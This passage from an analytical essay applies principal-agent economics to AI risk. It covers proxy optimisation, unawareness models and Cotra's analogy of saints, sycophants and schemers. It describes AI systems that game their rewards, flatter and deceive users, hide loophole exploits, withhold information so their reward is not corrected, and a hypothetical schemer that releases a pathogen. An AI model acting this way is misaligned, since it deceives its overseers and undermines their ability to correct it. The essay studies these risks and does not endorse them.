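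Phelps and Ranson argued that conflicts like this are likely because developers train a model before anyone gives it a particular job. Many people with different values then use the same model, and a shopper can't retrain it to share hers. Even without pay, an AI system may therefore have something like a positive c, the salesman's cost of doing the job properly, if the shopper's wishes go against what its developer trained it to do. She can't fix that by offering a bonus.

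One of the two described the study in a comment under *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, agreeing with Hanson that people should look for empirical evidence. The result shows that conflict occurs, but not how much the principal loses from it. An agent that declines to buy a shopper's preferred brand and one that empties her bank account have both overridden her, but the second does far more harm. To test Hanson's claim about losses, researchers would have to compare what the principal gets with what a completely loyal agent would have got her, then repeat the comparison with more capable models and larger sums.

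The difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mildly supports Hanson. An opportunistic agent exploits what its principal can't see, and the behaviour of GPT-4, the more capable model, depended less on who knew what. But OpenAI also trained the two models differently, and much more capable systems have since replaced both.

### What "bounded" can mean

A shareholder in a large American company can lose a percent or two of her investment to fraud each year, while the loss in Uganda was most of a grant. Both are consistent with the claim that agency losses are bounded, but only the first fits Hanson's description of them as modest. The institutions around the agent seem to explain much of the difference, so the American figure is a poor guide to AI agents unless auditors can inspect them, courts can enforce rules against those responsible, and rivals can replace them.

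These measurements also have an upper limit. A shareholder can't lose more than she paid for her shares, and an official can't steal more than the whole grant. A study that reports losses as a share of the money entrusted will therefore miss any harm beyond that amount. For example, a ruler whose general deposes him loses far more than the army's budget. Christiano's catastrophe would be a loss of this kind, so research on fraud or missing grants couldn't have detected it.

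Principals also avoid delegating when they expect to lose. In the salesman example, the owner kept him at home when a botched visit would have cost her 350, so a survey of dishonest salesmen would have missed him. Dyck and Zingales found signs of the same behaviour among investors. In countries where the private benefits of control were one standard deviation higher, the value of shares held by outsiders, relative to national output, was 48% lower. The 65% for Brazil therefore comes from companies that had found outside shareholders despite the risk, and it excludes those that never tried or that investors refused to fund.

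This selection partly supports Hanson, because it shows principals protecting themselves by refusing to delegate. It also lowers the average observed loss below what it would be if people delegated without knowing the risks. Uganda's government sent out its grants for years before a survey showed how little was arriving. A company that adopts AI agents because its competitors have done so may be as badly informed, and may not feel free to refuse.

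## Agents that optimise a proxy

The AI system that closes customers' tickets without resolving them works hard at the goal somebody gave it and takes nothing for itself, but the goal is wrong. The salesman model leaves out such losses, though economists have other models for agents who are paid for the wrong thing.

### Rewarding one task out of several

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied agents who divide their attention among several tasks when the principal can measure only some of them. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills, which the tests did not cover. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave her geography classes answers to a statewide test of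 basic skills to improve her performance rating.

Suppose a teacher will work eight hours a day for a salary and doesn't mind how she divides them. The benefit to the school is the number of hours she spends on tested skills multiplied by the number she spends on everything else. The head asks for four hours of each, so the school gets 4 × 4 = 16. If the head adds a bonus for test scores, an hour on tested skills pays better than an hour on anything else, so she spends all her time on them and perhaps stays for a ninth hour. The measured work then more than doubles, but the benefit falls to 9 × 0 = 0. The school would be better off without her because it would save her salary.

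Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that in cases like this the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the agent doesn't mind risk. When the tasks compete less directly, a small bonus may be worthwhile. Let B₁ be the value of a little more effort on the measured task and B₂ the value of a little more on the unmeasured one. Let k be the amount of unmeasured effort that each unit of measured effort displaces. The best bonus is then a positive multiple of

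B₁ − k × B₂

If B₁ is 3, B₂ is 5 and k is 0.8, this comes to −1, so the head would ideally penalise good scores. But a teacher could then earn money by lowering her students' scores, so the head does best to offer no bonus. This is true even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

These results mostly support Hanson, because a principal who understands the problem can avoid much of the loss by weakening the incentive. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought this helped explain why so few employment contracts contain incentive pay. Fast-food franchisees, for example, kept at least 90% of their sales after royalties, while managers of very similar company-owned restaurants typically received no incentive pay. A principal can also give the measured tasks to one agent and the unmeasured tasks to another.

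But a fixed wage works only if the agent does a reasonable job without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed that people enjoy working up to a point, and that within that limit they will divide their time as the principal asks. An AI system trained only to maximise a score may have no comparable tendency to do the task well when developers weaken the reward. Language models may be more like the teacher in this respect, since they learn a great deal from human writing before anyone rewards them for a particular task.

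### What the contract leaves out

Developers often train an AI system with a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares reward functions to incomplete contracts, which don't specify what should happen in every circumstance. Contracts have gaps because nobody can think of everything, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify some of the things that matter. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose and expect to renegotiate when they know more. Designers of reward functions face similar difficulties.

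Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. When a vase later stands in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward doesn't depend on vases. A person whose contract paid only for boxes would walk around the vase, because she would expect to pay for breaking it, lose her job, or at least feel ashamed, although her contract mentions none of this. She would also know when to make an exception, for example if the boxes held medical equipment that patients urgently needed.

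Law and social norms fill in much of what the principal forgot to specify. The executives and officials in studies of fraud all knew these rules, even if they broke some of them. An agent that followed only its written instructions might cause losses that those studies could not have recorded.

The robot example is dated, since a current language model can usually predict that people would object to a broken vase. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted AI systems to predict what a community would condemn and also weigh that against taking an action. A system could make the prediction and still ignore it when choosing what to do. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) wrote that although AI agents are optimisers, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". They also suggested that developers could design agents that do not shirk, which would make some monitoring unnecessary.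 Such an agent might still knock over the vase, even though it would not need an incentive like the salesman's bonus.

### When the measure rises and value falls

Suppose an AI system manages a clinic. It can use x units of resources to see new patients and y units to follow up earlier ones, where x + y cannot exceed 10. The value to the clinic's owner is ln x + ln y, so extra resources for either activity help less and less, and having almost none for one of them is disastrous. The owner measures only x, by counting new appointments, and tells the system to make it as large as possible.

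At the start x is 2 and y is 5, so three units are idle. The system first puts these to work, which helps the owner. After that it can increase x only by taking resources from y.

| New patients (x) | Follow-up (y) | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 6 | 4 | 3.18 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

The appointment count rises throughout, but once x passes about 8.87, the owner is worse off than if the system had done nothing. From 9.9 onwards, each tenfold cut in follow-up lowers the value to her by roughly another 2.3, without limit.

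Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this result. They made four main assumptions:

- The principal cares about several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better.
- The proxy includes only some of those attributes.
- Resources are limited, and more of any attribute uses up more of them.
- The agent keeps improving the proxy until it can go no higher, and nobody changes the proxy in the meantime.

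If the process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes.

This might not hurt the principal much, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also worked out when her loss can grow without limit. For any level of utility, however low, pushing an attribute further and further in either direction must eventually exhaust resources or take utility below that level. This condition is called compactness, and diminishing returns help to satisfy it. The minimum value of at least one attribute missing from the proxy must also be low enough. When both conditions hold, the principal eventually loses, whichever attributes she chose for the proxy and however the agent pursues it.

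A reviewer quoted in NeurIPS's published review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) summarised the theorem roughly as the claim that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if an arbitrarily bad region exists. This is a little unfair, because the theorem also explains why the agent would go there, but the unlimited loss does depend on what the model allows. The meta-review also reported a concern about whether the results apply to current real-world settings.

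### How bad the worst outcome has to be

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper from 2026, re-examines the model and finds the compactness condition both too weak and too strong.

It is too weak because the principal may still end up better off. Suppose regulations require the clinic to keep at least 2 units for follow-up. The system then stops at (8, 2), where the owner gets 2.77, more than the 2.30 she started with. The theorem guarantees harm only if the minimum is low enough, and in practice it may not be.

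Requiring an unlimited loss is too strong because it excludes any case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose we measure the owner's value as x × y instead of ln x + ln y. Both formulas rank every outcome in the same order, but the value now starts at 10, peaks at 25 and falls towards zero, so she can never lose more than the 10 she began with. The system behaves as before and does the same damage to follow-up care. An economist can therefore fairly object that the unlimited loss comes from the choice of scale. But the loss is still large, because even on the second scale the owner loses nearly all the value she started with.

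Neth proposes a condition, Actual Balance, that avoids both problems. Some attribute missing from the proxy must be above its minimum today, and every feasible outcome with that attribute at its minimum must be worse than today. The clinic meets this condition if follow-up can fall to 1, because even the best outcome with follow-up at 1 is worth 2.20, less than today's value, but it doesn't if follow-up can't fall below 2. The condition depends only on how the outcomes rank, so the result is the same for both formulas.

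He also distinguishes "ideal proxy loss", which compares the final outcome with the best one possible, from "actual proxy loss", which compares it with the starting point. Ideal proxy loss resembles agency cost, which compares an agent with a perfectly loyal one. When follow-up stops at 2, the ideal loss is about 0.45 and the actual loss is negative, because the owner has gained. When it stops at 1, the ideal loss is 1.02 and the actual loss is 0.11. Christiano's catastrophe requires a large actual loss, which does not necessarily occur even when a proxy is far from ideal.

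All of these results concern the long run. Neth points out that they don't establish how quickly the harm arrives, which depends on how the agent moves from one state to the next.

### Stopping near the peak

An economist would reply that a sensible owner would stop the system near the peak rather than let x reach 9.9. She wouldn't need to be precise. At (6, 4) she gets 3.18, almost as good as the best possible 3.22, and she would have to overshoot the peak by nearly four units to end up worse off than at the start. She could also tell the system to stop after reaching a certain number of appointments, a weaker incentive of the kind Holmstrom and Milgrom recommended.

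This reply is correct if the owner can observe y. If she sees only the appointment count, she can't distinguish the move from 2 to 5, which helps her, from the move from 5 to 9.9, which ruins her. This assumes she doesn't know that the total is limited to 10, since otherwise she could infer from a count corresponding to x = 9 that y is at most 1. But managers often don't know exactly what resources a system has or what it could divert.

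The principal might manage with less information if she could tell whether things were getting better or worse overall. She could then let the system pursue the proxy, stop it when true value starts to fall, and look for a better proxy. Neth calls this "chill optimization". He notes that the harm may be delayed, as when patients who missed their follow-up fall ill a year later. It may also be hard to tell whether the proxy or something else caused the decline. The approach also requires the system to let people switch it off.

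There may also be no obvious point at which to stop. In a comment under *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020), Donald Hobson imagined an AI system in charge of law enforcement that might begin with education programmes and cuts in lead pollution, and eventually use nanotechnology to rewire people's brains. He saw no sharp line between these measures.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed two remedies. The first limits the agent's impact by requiring it to leave every missing attribute unchanged. In the clinic, y would stay at 5 and x would stop at 5, which happens to be the best outcome. If the system started from (2, 2), it would stop at (8, 2), and the owner would gain but fall short of the best outcome. The main difficulty is getting a system to leave alone the many things that nobody has listed.

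The second remedy is to keep updating the proxy. At each review, the principal works out which attributes would benefit her most from a little more resource. In the clinic, the benefit per extra unit is 1 divided by what the activity already has. At the start this is 0.5 for new patients and 0.2 for follow-up, so x is the right proxy. At (6, 4) an extra unit of follow-up is worth more, so she should switch the proxy to y. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that small steps like this always help, provided the agent doesn't waste resources or move too fast for the principal to react. If the system shifts one unit between reviews, she discovers the problem at (6, 4), but if it shifts 4.9 units, she doesn't discover it until (9.9, 0.1).

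The guarantee no longer holds if the agent may be wasteful. A system might give up a lot of follow-up for one more appointment, so the only safe choice against the worst case is to switch it off immediately. The principal can in theory reach the best possible outcome by combining the two remedies. But Neth objects that the principal would have to know how much each attribute matters at every stage, and that a principal who could measure all that would hardly need a proxy. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also warned that, with updating, a strategic system might withhold information so that people leave its original reward in place.

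The clinic example also bears on Hanson's claim about smarter agents. Suppose a weak system can't find ways to raise x above 6, which leaves the owner with 3.18. A more capable system with the same instructions raises x to 9.9 and leaves her with −0.01. Greater capability makes the agent more harmful in this case, with everything else equal, including the proxy. Hanson could answer that a rational owner would give the more capable system different instructions, but the owner would have to realise that they were needed.

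In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) take this argument much further. They consider agents with fixed objectives that reward outcomes, whatever actions produced them. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing almost any such objective brings about a catastrophe, while an agent that acts at random does little harm. One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Only a competent agent could cause a disaster there, because a random one would struggle to get a single change accepted and the grid would carry on much as before.

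Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as an outcome much worse for the principal than what she had before she used the agent. Writing an objective good enough to avoid one would require an impractically large amount of information about her preferences. If she supplies it by choosing between pairs of outcomes, each choice gives at most one bit. They also proved that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount can avoid catastrophe and still produce something valuable. A clinic system that can't push x past 6 is limited in this way.

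Marklund and colleagues' argument depends on the objective staying fixed and on the agent knowing very well how its choices affect the world. They acknowledge that revising the objective typically solves the problem in known cases, and companies do revise their objectives. They have therefore identified a danger in leaving a capable system to pursue one measure, but have not shown that people will do so.

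### Two centuries of proxies

Ben Garfinkel observes that life has kept improving while people pursued proxies harder. This is the main evidence that people adjust in time. Anyone who believes Part I of Christiano's scenario needs to explain why the future should be different.

One explanation comes from the clinic example, where the owner's life improves as x rises from 2 to 5, while the system pursues the proxy harder. Even at (8, 2), well past the peak, she is better off than when she started. We should therefore expect a long record of improvement before the harmful stage, and we can't use that record to judge how close that stage is.

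Economic growth makes the record even harder to interpret. Suppose new technology doubles the clinic's limit from 10 to 20, but the system leaves only 1 unit for follow-up. The owner gets ln 19 = 2.94, which is better than her original 2.30 but far below the 4.61 that an even split would give her. People could likewise be losing most of the benefits of new technology and still live better than their grandparents. But growth doesn't always leave the owner better off. If the system left only 0.1 units for follow-up, she would get 0.69, which is less than she had originally.

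The historical evidence still has some value. If heavier use of proxies usually did severe harm, we would expect to see more places where life got worse as measurement spread. The record also includes people's corrections. When a measure caused visible trouble, they could drop it, add another or pass a law. So history gives some reason to expect that people will notice and correct future failures too, as long as they can still see what is going wrong and change what the agents are doing. Christiano argues that they will gradually lose both abilities, and we can't tell from the past two centuries whether he is right.

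In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel said he wanted the arguments for AI risk to be "much more sussed out" before he urged people to leave other good work to work on AI. After recording it, he wrote that he was "pretty persuaded" by Carlier and Davidson's conclusion that economists' findings don't transfer easily to AI risk, though he thought the question needed more work. Their conclusion counts against relying on Hanson's objection, but Garfinkel could consistently accept it and keep his own point about history, which doesn't depend on economists' models.

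### AI systems that game their measures

AI researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system finds a way to score well that its designers didn't intend. Neth cites experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, published in 2023, in which optimising a simplified model of the reward produced curves much like the clinic's, with true performance rising and then falling. He also cites evidence that language models flatter and deceive users because users reward it, and that they exploit loopholes in coding tasks and conceal it.

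Gaming of this kind also makes it harder to find out what a system can do. Suppose a tester gives a model 100 programming tasks. The model solves 40 properly and passes another 30 by exploiting a flaw in the tests. It scores 70% if the tester counts those 30 as successes and 40% if she counts them as failures. A company that sees only the 70% may give the model work it can't do.

None of this shows how much damage reward hacking would do outside a test. A model that cheats on a coding exercise may only waste a few hours, and Marklund and colleagues describe most examples in the earlier literature as benign. Researchers caught the cases we know about, as Hanson could also point out, but they were looking for reward hacking. A customer who checks only whether software passes its tests may pay for software that does nothing except pass them.

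## Agents more capable than their principals

The clinic's owner did worse with a more capable system because she gave it the same instructions she would give a weaker one. An owner as clever as the system would have known to change them. Christiano objected in the comments under Hanson's post that economists' models assume a principal as clever as the agent. The agent in these models is infinitely smart, as Hanson had said, but so is the principal, so the models can't show what happens when only the agent is that smart.

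### Whether intelligence works like information

Christiano thought most economists would treat a more intelligent agent as one with more information. For example, a client might give her accountant all her receipts. The tax code is public, so in principle she could work out the best return herself, but in practice she can't. An economist would model this by assuming the accountant knows something she doesn't. Christiano said many problems of "imperfect information" are really like this, and he expected a gap in intelligence to produce similar agency costs.

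Hanson replied that only particular kinds of information cause agency problems, such as information about the agent's ability and effort. An accountant who also knows a lot of chemistry, for example, is no harder to employ. Hanson saw no obvious reason why smarter agents should have much more of the information that causes problems, and he said that in human experience they don't seem to be worse agents. Economists have some models in which a principal of limited rationality employs a perfectly rational agent, and he said that these "don't display huge added agency rents". He wrote that anyone who thinks relative intelligence causes large agency problems should offer a concrete model in which it does.

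A gap in intelligence can hide effort, though. If the client can't follow the return, she can't tell whether the accountant looked hard for deductions or stopped at the obvious ones, even if she sits beside him all day. But this only puts her in the position of the owner who can't watch her salesman prepare, and that owner never lost more than about 16 out of a possible 74. A much larger loss would have to come from something other than hidden effort, so Hanson may still be right that the losses are modest, even if Christiano is right that intelligence works like information.

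### The search for a weaker principal

Wei Dai found it hard to believe that a limited principal would lose so little to a perfectly rational agent. He suspected that the models Hanson had mentioned made assumptions that wouldn't hold for people and advanced AI, and asked which ones they were. Hanson sent him a Google Scholar search for "principal agent". Dai answered that he had already looked through the five review papers cited in Hanson's post and found no such models. Hanson then suggested adding "bounded rationality" to the search and linked three papers. According to Dai, all three limited the rationality of either the agent alone or both sides equally.

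Another reader asked Hanson to consider an extreme case, a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If smarter agents make agency problems only slightly worse, this system should leave most of what people value intact, which the reader thought absurd. The reader agreed that such a system might never exist and used it only to clarify the disagreement.

For *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson searched more thoroughly and consulted several contract theorists. They found two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. In one, Zhao's *Moral Hazard With Unawareness* (2008), either side may fail to think of something the other could do and be surprised by it after they sign the contract. The economist Takuro Yamashita told Carlier and Davidson that theorists could certainly limit the principal,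 but mostly hadn't because of the questions they were asking. They often ask, for example, how a sophisticated firm profits from its customers' mistakes. One reader complained that Carlier and Davidson hadn't described how they searched, which matters because much of their argument depends on what they failed to find.

Economists may have studied unequal parties more than this suggests. In models of firms and their customers, the firm counts as the principal because it writes the contract, so the customer, who is the weaker party, is the agent. Zhao (2010), in *Unawareness and Contracts*, gives the example of customers who buy a printer and are then surprised by the cost of cartridges. The cleverer party gains at the other's expense, as critics expect AI agents to do. But the customer loses only the price of some cartridges, and she can buy a different printer once she notices.

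Hanson's statement about limited principals therefore had little support that other people could check. But the failed searches don't prove him wrong, since they found no models with huge losses either.

### Actions the principal never thought of

The owner of the firm knows that her salesman might turn up unprepared, although she can't see whether he does. It may never have occurred to her that he could win the order by giving the customer her confidential designs. Economists call this second kind of ignorance *unawareness*. Zhao distinguishes it from uncertainty, in which a person knows that she doesn't know.

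Suppose leaking the designs costs the salesman nothing, wins the order 95% of the time, and harms the owner by 500 whether or not he wins. She has offered her usual bonus of 20. Preparing honestly still nets him 10, but leaking nets him 0.95 × 20 = 19, so he leaks the designs. The owner then expects 0.95 × (100 − 20) − 500 = −424, compared with zero if she had never sent him.

If she had thought of the leak, she would have offered no bonus. Any bonus large enough to make him prepare would give him even more reason to leak, but without one he would have nothing to gain from leaking. He would go unprepared, and she would expect 50.

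| Who has thought of the leak | Bonus offered | Salesman nets | Owner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | 10 | 64 |
| Only the owner | 20 | 10 | 64 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Only the salesman | 20 | 19 | −424 |

Compared with when neither of them thinks of the leak, the owner loses 14 when both do and 488 when only the salesman does. Hanson could be right that agents and principals who become cleverer together have much the same problems as before, but the owner could still face disaster if only the salesman does.

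The salesman's rent rises only from 10 to 19 because he gains very little from the harm he does. So even if Hanson is right that models with limited principals show no huge added rents, the principals could still suffer huge losses. Anyone checking Hanson's claim would need to look at the whole agency cost, not just the agent's rent.

The owner could avoid this disaster without working out what the salesman's trick is, as long as she suspected that he might have one. Suppose she thinks there is a chance q that he has some trick this harmful. Offering the bonus then gives her 64 − 488q on average, while offering none still gives her 50, so she should drop the bonus once q exceeds about 3%.

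Economists can't represent unawareness just by giving the principal less information in their standard model of knowledge. Zhao sets out the reason, which he takes from a 1998 paper by Dekel and colleagues:

1. If the owner is unaware of the leak, she can't know that she is unaware of it. The statement "she doesn't know that she is unaware of the leak" is therefore true in every possible situation.
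2. In the standard model, people know whatever is true in every possible situation, so she knows this statement.
3. But someone who is unaware of the leak is also unaware of her own unawareness, so she can't know any such statement about it.

Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, so in the standard model nobody is ever unaware of anything. Newer models avoid the contradiction by leaving whole questions out of a person's picture of the world. For example, a job applicant might ask whether the salary is high or low but never think to ask whether the working conditions are good or bad. He then sees two possible jobs when there are four.

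Christiano's comparison with information works for an accountant whose client can't check his reasoning, but not for an agent who thinks of something his principal has never considered. A more intelligent agent would presumably have such ideas more often.

### What models of unawareness have found

The salesman might be the unaware one instead. Suppose he has always prepared for his visits and has never realized he could skip the preparation. The owner can pay him a flat 6 and keep 74, the most the arrangement could give her. Offering a bonus for success might only draw his attention to the choice. *Incentives for Unaware Agents* (von Thadden and Zhao, 2012) studies this situation. In its model, agents who haven't thought about how hard to work follow their habits. If those habits are good enough, the principal does best to leave effort out of the contract.

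The choice is harder when the owner can't tell which salesmen know they can skip preparation. If she pays everyone a flat 6, those salesmen will skip it, and she keeps only 50 − 6 = 44 from each of them. If she offers everyone the bonus of 20, she keeps 64 from each. The flat wage is better only if more than two thirds of the salesmen are unaware. Von Thadden and Zhao found a similar threshold in their more general model. The best contracts preserve unawareness when it is common, and the few aware agents earn large rents. When unawareness is rare, the best contracts state performance targets openly, which makes everyone aware.

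Their model covers the reverse of the AI case, since the principal understands everything and the agent doesn't. It still bears on Hanson's claim that smarter agents are no more troublesome. If the salesman becomes clever enough to realise that he can skip preparation, and nothing else about him changes, the owner keeps 64 instead of 74, which is a small loss.

*Optimal Delegation and Information Transmission under Limited Awareness* (Auster and Pavoni, 2021) studies an agent who knows of more options than his principal. Suppose a head office lets a manager choose his division's budget. His ideal budget depends on market conditions that only he can see, and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The head office would always prefer to spend 10 less than the manager's ideal. As in other models of optimal delegation, the head office can only decide which budgets to allow.

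If the head office knows every option, it should let the manager choose anything up to 80. When his ideal is above 80, it averages 90, so the head office's ideal averages 80. But suppose the head office hasn't thought of any plan that costs about 80. The manager can then describe every plan except those between roughly 72 and 88, and the head office must either allow 88 or limit him to 72. He would choose 88 only when his ideal is above 80. In those cases the head office's ideal averages 80, which is halfway between 72 and 88, so the head office is indifferent. Auster and Pavoni assume that it then allows what he prefers. By hiding the moderate plans, the manager gets permission for a more expensive plan than the head office would otherwise allow.

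The head office loses very little when the manager hides options. We can use the model's formulas to calculate the typical (root-mean-square) gap between the chosen budget and the head office's ideal. The gap is 9.3 if the head office knows every option and 9.8 if the manager hides some. It would be 28.9 if the head office didn't delegate and fixed the budget at 40. The manager hides more when the two sides disagree more. If he wanted to spend 20 above the head office's ideal, he would hide every option from about 43 to 77, which would raise the typical gap from 17.1 to 19.1.

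These numbers support Hanson, but the model leaves little room for disaster. The manager and the head office want nearly the same thing, so even with complete freedom he would overspend by only 10. The head office also correctly foresees what will happen under any list of budgets it approves. Options it hasn't thought of can't hurt it directly, because the manager may choose only from that list.

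That protection depends on how the principal writes the contract. Auster and Pavoni point out that a fully aware principal gets the same result whether she lists what she permits or what she forbids. For an unaware principal, a list of forbidden actions leaves the agent free to do anything she hasn't thought of. The owner could have prevented the leak by allowing her salesman only to show the catalogue and quote the standard prices, provided he obeyed. But people often want a clever agent because he may find methods they wouldn't. An AI agent with a goal and broad access to a computer can use any method nobody has blocked, so its position is closer to the salesman's than to the manager's.

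Unawareness can even help the principal. In a second version of the model, the manager can propose new budgets after seeing the market. A fully aware head office would ask why he proposed 75 rather than 74 or 76 and grow suspicious. A head office that hasn't thought of those alternatives draws a cruder conclusion and accepts more of his proposals, and both sides can gain from the better communication.

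Economists have continued to study principals who know less than their agents. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure Under Unawareness*, consider a principal who doesn't know all the costs a contractor might have. Suppose a homeowner believes that any contractor would spend between 50 and 70 on her kitchen, and no other cost has occurred to her. If a contractor's costs are 90, he has good reason to tell her that such costs are possible, because otherwise she won't offer enough for him to take the job. If a technique she has never heard of lets him do it for 20, he keeps quiet and collects a price meant for someone with higher costs. In the paper's model, when the principal is unaware only of low costs, no contractor tells her about them. But she still gets the work she ordered at a price she agreed to, so she loses only the savings she might have made.

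Francetich and Schipper also describe work by Pram and Schipper (2025) on how to reveal such knowledge. In one procedure, contractors report their costs, a mediator tells them all about any possibilities the reports reveal, and they may then revise their reports. This repeats until nobody has anything to add. In theory, the result is efficient given the participants' combined knowledge, but the procedure can't protect a principal against a possibility that none of them has thought of.

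Some results suggest that principals delegate more when their agents are further ahead of them, so the people most at risk are also the least careful. Lei and Zhao (2021), in *Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies*, model an investor who relies on a financial expert. An investor who is aware of fewer possibilities tends to let the expert choose from more projects, which gives him a stronger reason to keep her ignorant. If she already knows of most possibilities, he tells her the rest. Calcagno and Monticone (2011), in *Financial Literacy and the Demand for Financial Advice*, found that knowledgeable investors are more likely to consult advisers, while those who know less either invest without advice or hand over the whole decision and bear the agency costs.

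### Whether such models are worth building

The leaked designs show how easily a model can produce a disaster. The economist Daniel Garrett made this point when Carlier and Davidson asked him about an AI system that controls the climate. Suppose the principal rewards the system for reducing carbon dioxide, assuming it will capture and store the gas. If a chemical reaction could also remove the gas but would indirectly kill everyone, the principal may end up rewarding the system for killing everyone. Garrett thought economists might have given this kind of unawareness little attention because the conclusion is "so immediate". He added that nobody should take their work to mean such perverse incentives can't occur.

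Carlier and Davidson concluded that we wouldn't learn much about AI accidents from more models of this kind. Theorists would have to guess what actions a superintelligent system could take, and the conclusion would follow from the guess. The main disagreement is about whether people will overlook a catastrophic action, and these models assume that they will. The AI scientist Yann LeCun, for example, thought that simple terms in a system's objective would easily rule out harmful actions. We can't use a model to check whether his list of terms would be complete.

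Hanson disagreed, pointing out that supply and demand is a useful model even though its conclusions follow quite directly from its assumptions. He also argued that unawareness is already very common in real delegation. If models without it failed to explain a large share of real agency problems, economists would have plenty of reason to build models with it. In his view, critics therefore had to claim either that unawareness with AI is of a very different type or scale, or that modelling it would be a real contribution to economics. If they claimed the second, he thought they had a mild duty to build the models themselves.

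His point about simple models is persuasive. The leak example is trivial, but it separates the salesman's rent from the owner's loss and suggests the owner should change her behaviour on a 3% suspicion. Neither result is obvious from the statement that unforeseen actions can be harmful. We have also learned from more elaborate models, for example about the difference between listing what an agent may do and listing what he may not.

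His point about real delegation also matters because measurements of what principals lose already include the effects of unawareness. Uganda's government didn't know how little of its school money was reaching schools, and the loss researchers recorded reflects that ignorance. If human agents often thought of disastrous actions that their principals had missed, and had reason to take them, we would expect to see more ruined principals. But those agents were about as intelligent as their principals, and people can usually imagine most of what another person might do, if only because they could do it themselves.

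Carlier or Davidson accepted in reply that the older scenario of a sudden leap in AI requires unawareness on a very different scale from anything in ordinary life. They counted this against the scenario, but argued that such unawareness follows fairly naturally if a sudden and massive gap in intelligence could appear. A slower scenario would give people more chances to be surprised by small harms first, and to become as suspicious as the owner needed to be. How much this helps depends on whether the small surprises come from the same kinds of action as the large ones.

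### Two rich children

Hanson used his example of a twelve-year-old heir to argue that a weak principal can do well with very able agents. Cotra (2021) used a similar example in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* to argue nearly the opposite. In her version, an eight-year-old has inherited a company worth $1 trillion and has no trusted adult to advise them. The child must hire someone to run the company, manage the fortune and make the decisions a parent would make. The child gets no résumés or references and must choose using whatever interview or work trial they can devise.

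Cotra divides the applicants into three groups. "Saints" want to serve the child's long-term interests. "Sycophants" do whatever pleases the child in the short term or satisfies the letter of their instructions. "Schemers" want the company's wealth and power for themselves. The child could try several tests:

- **Asking candidates to explain their plans.** The child can't tell which plans are good, so a sycophant may win with a terrible one that sounds convincing, and a schemer will say whatever gets the job.
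- **Choosing whoever decides as the child would.** Someone who really runs a company like an eight-year-old will probably ruin it, and a schemer can imitate the child until the trial ends.
- **Letting several candidates run things for a while.** The child can compare how happy or rich each one made them, but sycophants and schemers will both make sure that those results look good.

In Cotra's analogy, training an AI system is like hiring, because training searches through many possible models for one that performs well. Developers who judge the models only by their behaviour are in the child's position. An influence-seeking system of the kind Christiano described would be a schemer, while one that pursues a proxy is more like a sycophant. Cotra imagines a biotechnology system that earns approval by developing vaccines quickly, and so might secretly release a pathogen that it already knows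 how to counter. The salesman leaked the designs for much the same reason, as this was an easy way to win a reward that the principal had meant for something else.

Hanson asks whether a more capable agent is worse for the child, while Cotra asks whether the child can tell what a capable agent wants. More ability is plainly better in a saint, but it does harm when it helps a schemer pass the test. Suppose half the applicants are saints and half are schemers, the test rejects no saints, and the child picks at random from those who pass. If the applicants are mediocre and the test catches 80% of the schemers, the child hires a schemer about 17% of the time. If they are brilliant and the test catches only 10%, that rises to 47%. Hanson's conclusion could still hold if a brilliant saint is worth enough more than a mediocre one to justify the risk, but that depends on how much a schemer can take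 as well as how much the saint adds.

Cotra's child also lacks most of what protects the principals in economists' models. The child has to hire someone, and apparently has no court or guardian to turn to. Hanson didn't say what protections his heir has, but rich children usually have trustees, lawyers and relatives who watch one another. Part of the disagreement is therefore about these protections, which can matter as much when the managers are mediocre as when they are brilliant.

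In other ways, Cotra's analogy may be too pessimistic. Her applicants arrive with their motives formed, while developers shape a model's motives as they train it. Cotra calls the analogy imperfect and reports that optimists think it makes AI systems sound too human. Optimists expect training to find saints fairly easily. For example, if developers reward honest answers to questions they can check, the model may also answer honestly on questions they can't check. Pessimists expect schemers to be easier to find. Economists' models take the agent's preferences as given, so they can't settle this disagreement.

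Christiano answered Hanson's example of the heir differently. He thought the child would be worse off once the king next door acquired much smarter advisers. To keep up, the child would have to run a kingdom too complex for a child to understand, and hand more and more decisions to advisers. The child might know the advisers were dangerous and still be unable to dismiss them. Hanson again asked for a model, one in which two competitors both end up worse off because the agents available to them have become more capable. Carlier and Davidson suspected that such a model could be built. In a war, for example, a principal might reasonably accept a serious risk from an AI system even though the risk left humanity as a whole worse off. They thought the model would belong to public economics, which studies harm to third parties, rather than to the theory of agency.

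## Monitoring an agent's work

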